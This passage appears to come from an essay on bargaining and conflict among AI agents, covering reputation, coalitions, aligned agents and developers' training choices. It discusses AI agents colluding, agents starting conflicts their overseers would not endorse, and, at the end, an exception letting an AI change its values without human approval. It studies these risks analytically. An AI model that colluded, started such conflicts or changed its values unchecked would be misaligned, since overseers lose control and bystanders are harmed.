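A model with a single encounter can still include reputation if the encounter takes time, as in Abreu and Gul's model, where the players have only one dispute. Conversely, agents who will meet again may behave as though they won't. For example, if today's dispute is 100 times larger than usual, a hard demand might gain 1,000 now and lose 10 in each later meeting. The agents would then keep to their earlier understanding only if they expected at least 100 more meetings.

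A fight may also prevent any later meeting. Torges notes that highly destructive weapons or irrevocable commitments could rule out further bargaining. A single game is therefore a reasonable model of a dispute over control of a successor or a war that one side won't survive, but a poor model of two trading agents who dispute computing capacity every week.

### One reputation in several disputes

Kuvalekar and Sanktjohanser extend Abreu and Gul's model to a central player who bargains with two others at once. The central player is either obstinate in both disputes or in neither, and everyone sees every concession. If she concedes to one opponent, the other learns that she isn't obstinate, so she loses both disputes.

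If the central player is at least as likely to be obstinate as either opponent, the outcome is the same as in two separate disputes. If one opponent (the strong one) is more likely to be obstinate than both other players, the link between the disputes never helps her and can hurt her. The strong opponent waits while she bargains with the weak one. Since giving way would now lose her both disputes, she will keep bargaining gradually only if the weak opponent gives way faster than he would in a separate dispute. His reputation for obstinacy therefore grows faster if he holds out, so he has less need to concede at the start, and she may have to concede instead. She loses most from the link when her reputation lies between those of her opponents.

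This suits an AI agent that bargains through many copies of one program, because what an opponent learns about one copy applies to the others. It applies less well if the copies have different instructions.

### Coalitions and outsiders

A deal that needs everyone's consent becomes harder to reach as the group grows. Suppose each agent has a 5% chance of having locked in a demand that no deal can meet. Two agents then fail to agree about 10% of the time, and ten agents fail about 40% of the time. If the ten can go ahead without any one member, they fail only about 9% of the time. Miettinen and Vanberg (2025), in *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining*, find a similar contrast when players choose their commitments strategically. Requiring all but one player to agree is enough to avoid the delays that unanimity can cause, so efficiency doesn't depend on a simple majority rule. Their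 earlier working paper suggests that long gaps between sessions add to the damage in large groups.

Among AI agents, however, the voting rule may matter less than which agents can sabotage the deal. If an excluded agent can destroy the resource, it has a veto under any voting rule.

An agent left out of a deal can also try to break it up. If any two of Alice, Bob and Carol can take all 100 units, Alice and Bob might agree on 50 each. Carol can then offer Bob 60 and keep 40, and Alice can outbid her in turn. No division is safe from every such offer. A binding agreement would end the bidding, but it would also reward whichever two agents sign first, much like a commitment race. A deal between two agents may also be bad for everyone else, yet a model that contains only Alice and Bob would count it as a success. *Multi-Agent Risks from Advanced AI* (Hammond et al., 2025) lists collusion as a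 separate failure, alongside miscoordination and conflict.

Outsiders can make a fight between two agents less likely. If an outsider, Carol, fines every hard demand 15 units, a hard demand is worth 45 against a soft opponent and −15 against a hard one. Each agent then does better by being soft, so both get 50. The modeller has to explain why Carol would impose the fine and why neither agent could bribe her.

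Even a hostile Carol might deter a fight. Suppose she attacks agents who have weakened each other, so that a clash leaves Alice and Bob with −30 each instead of 0. Each must then be 87.5% confident that the other will give way, rather than 80%, before the hard demand is worth making, and in the mixed equilibrium they fight 1.6% of the time instead of 4%. But Carol profits from a clash, so she has a reason to cause one, for instance by convincing each that the other will give way.

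Conditional commitments also become less secure with a third agent. Suppose all three agents submit devices that divide the resource equally and punish anyone who submits a different device. This is a Nash equilibrium, because no agent gains by switching alone. But if two agents can take everything, Alice and Bob can switch together and get 50 each. This can't happen with only two agents, because there is no third agent to exploit.

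### Whether aligned agents would avoid conflict

Modellers could treat each agent and its developer as one player if agents never started conflicts that their developers would reject. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni doubt that *intent alignment*, in which an AI tries to do what its overseer wants, would guarantee this. They call a conflict *unendorsed* if the overseer would not have approved of it on reflection when the AI was deployed. An aligned AI would start such a conflict only if consulting its overseer failed to prevent it and the AI either lacked some ability needed for cooperation or misunderstood what the overseer wants.

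Suppose Alice is 90% sure that Bob will be soft. She values a fight at 0, but her developer values it at −100 because of the harm to bystanders. She calculates that the hard demand is worth 54 and the soft one 49. For her developer, the hard demand is worth only 44, so if she asks, her developer will tell her to be soft.

Asking her developer doesn't help if the 90% estimate is wrong. If her developer also values a fight at 0 and has no better information about Bob, it will approve the hard demand. Bob's developer may do the same, in which case two aligned agents will fight even though both consulted their overseers. The two failures are therefore likely to occur together whenever overseers rely on their agents' own estimates. An agent may also not have time to consult its overseer.

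One objection to doing this research now is that aligned AI systems could later help to solve these problems much faster. Clifton, Martin and DiGiovanni accept this as a reason to postpone some of the research, but they note that early systems might lock in bad commitments before anyone has done it. They also argue that developers may be able to reduce conflict even if alignment fails, for example by not rewarding agents for beating each other.

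### Developers as players

Torges makes a similar case using the Cuban Missile Crisis. Both governments would have considered nuclear war a catastrophe, so both were aligned with human values in a broad sense, yet they came close to starting one. Torges doubts that superintelligence would have guaranteed that the leaders avoided this danger. More capable agents would still have to choose between different standards of fairness, and any rule for choosing might favour one side. They would then have to bargain over the rule, which raises the original problem.

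Torges thinks developers are better placed to solve this problem because they know less about who would benefit. Suppose two developers must choose between two bargaining rules, one that gives 60 to Alice and 40 to Bob, and one that does the reverse. If they know which is which, each developer gets 20 more under one rule than under the other. If they think the first rule has only a 55% chance of being the one that favours Alice, it is worth 51 to her developer and 49 to Bob's. Each could still lose about 50 if they fail to agree, so they have little reason to argue over which rule to use. Torges adds that people tend to be loss averse and not very sensitive to scale, which should make developers more interested in avoiding catastrophe than in getting a slightly larger share.

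The argument works best early, while developers don't yet know who would benefit. But at that stage they may also be unaware of the problem. As they learn more about their systems, they will take the danger more seriously but also have a clearer idea of which rule to insist on.

A model can include developers by treating their choice of how to train an agent as a move. If they can train only hard or soft agents, they are playing the 60/40 game themselves. Suppose they can also train agents to a shared standard, under which an agent is soft towards others trained to the standard and hard towards everyone else. The table gives the payoff to Alice's developer.

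| Alice's training | Bob trained to be soft | Bob trained to be hard | Bob trained to the standard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Soft | 50 | 40 | 40 |
| Hard | 60 | 0 | 0 |
| Standard | 60 | 0 | 50 |

The standard is never worse than always being hard. If both developers adopt it, neither gains by switching, so training makes an even split an equilibrium. But the developers still have to coordinate on this better equilibrium. If Bob's developer might train a hard agent instead, Alice's developer should prefer the standard to soft training only if she is more than 80% sure that he will adopt it.

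In Torges's own model, the outcome depends on timing. If one developer is clearly ahead, the other can adapt to the system it releases. In a close race, each may choose before seeing what the other has done. Requiring developers to test new systems against existing ones would help later developers adapt, but Torges warns that it might also encourage developers to race for the advantage of going first.

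Developers could avoid bargaining between their systems by building one system together. Torges prefers this option but expects it to be harder to organise. He knows of no case in which organisations merged or built a joint system to solve a coordination problem. Agreements on compatible features are easier to maintain because neither side gains by breaking them.

### The order in which abilities arrive

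Clifton gives the example of a country that attacks a rival because the rival will soon be much stronger. Suppose Alice and Bob dispute 100 units, of which 30 are available this year and 70 next year. If they fight now, each has an even chance of winning everything and loses 10 in the war, so fighting is worth 40 to each. By next year, Bob will be so strong that Alice would have only a 20% chance of winning. A war over the remaining 70 units would then be worth 4 to her, and Bob would have no reason to leave her more. Even if he gives her all 30 units this year, she gets only 34 by keeping the peace, so she attacks now.

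Bob would promise her 20 of the later units, which would give them 50 each. They settle if he can bind himself to this before he grows stronger, but if he becomes able to do so only afterwards, it is too late to prevent the war. Models with fixed abilities leave out this danger, because only the change in strength causes the war. With either this year's strengths or next year's, there are settlements that both prefer to war.

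Expectations about the order also matter. If Alice thinks Bob has a chance *v* of being able to bind himself in time, waiting is worth 34 + 16*v* to her, and she should wait if *v* is above 37.5%. News that commitment technology is close could therefore prevent a war before anyone has used the technology.

Being able to make commitments early helps only if agents can use them for agreements like this one. If agents can lock in crude demands years before they can verify each other's programs, they may race to do so. In the *Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, DiGiovanni therefore wants progress on cooperative commitments to come first.

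Developers may also remove a useful ability by accident. DiGiovanni gives the example of a rule that an AI must never change its values without human approval. If a war killed all humans, the AI could no longer adopt a surrogate goal to limit further damage. DiGiovanni suggests an exception for surrogate goals when the AI cannot reach any human, and expects it to add little risk of misalignment. But the developers would have to trust the AI to judge whether the exception applied, because nobody could check its judgment at the time.
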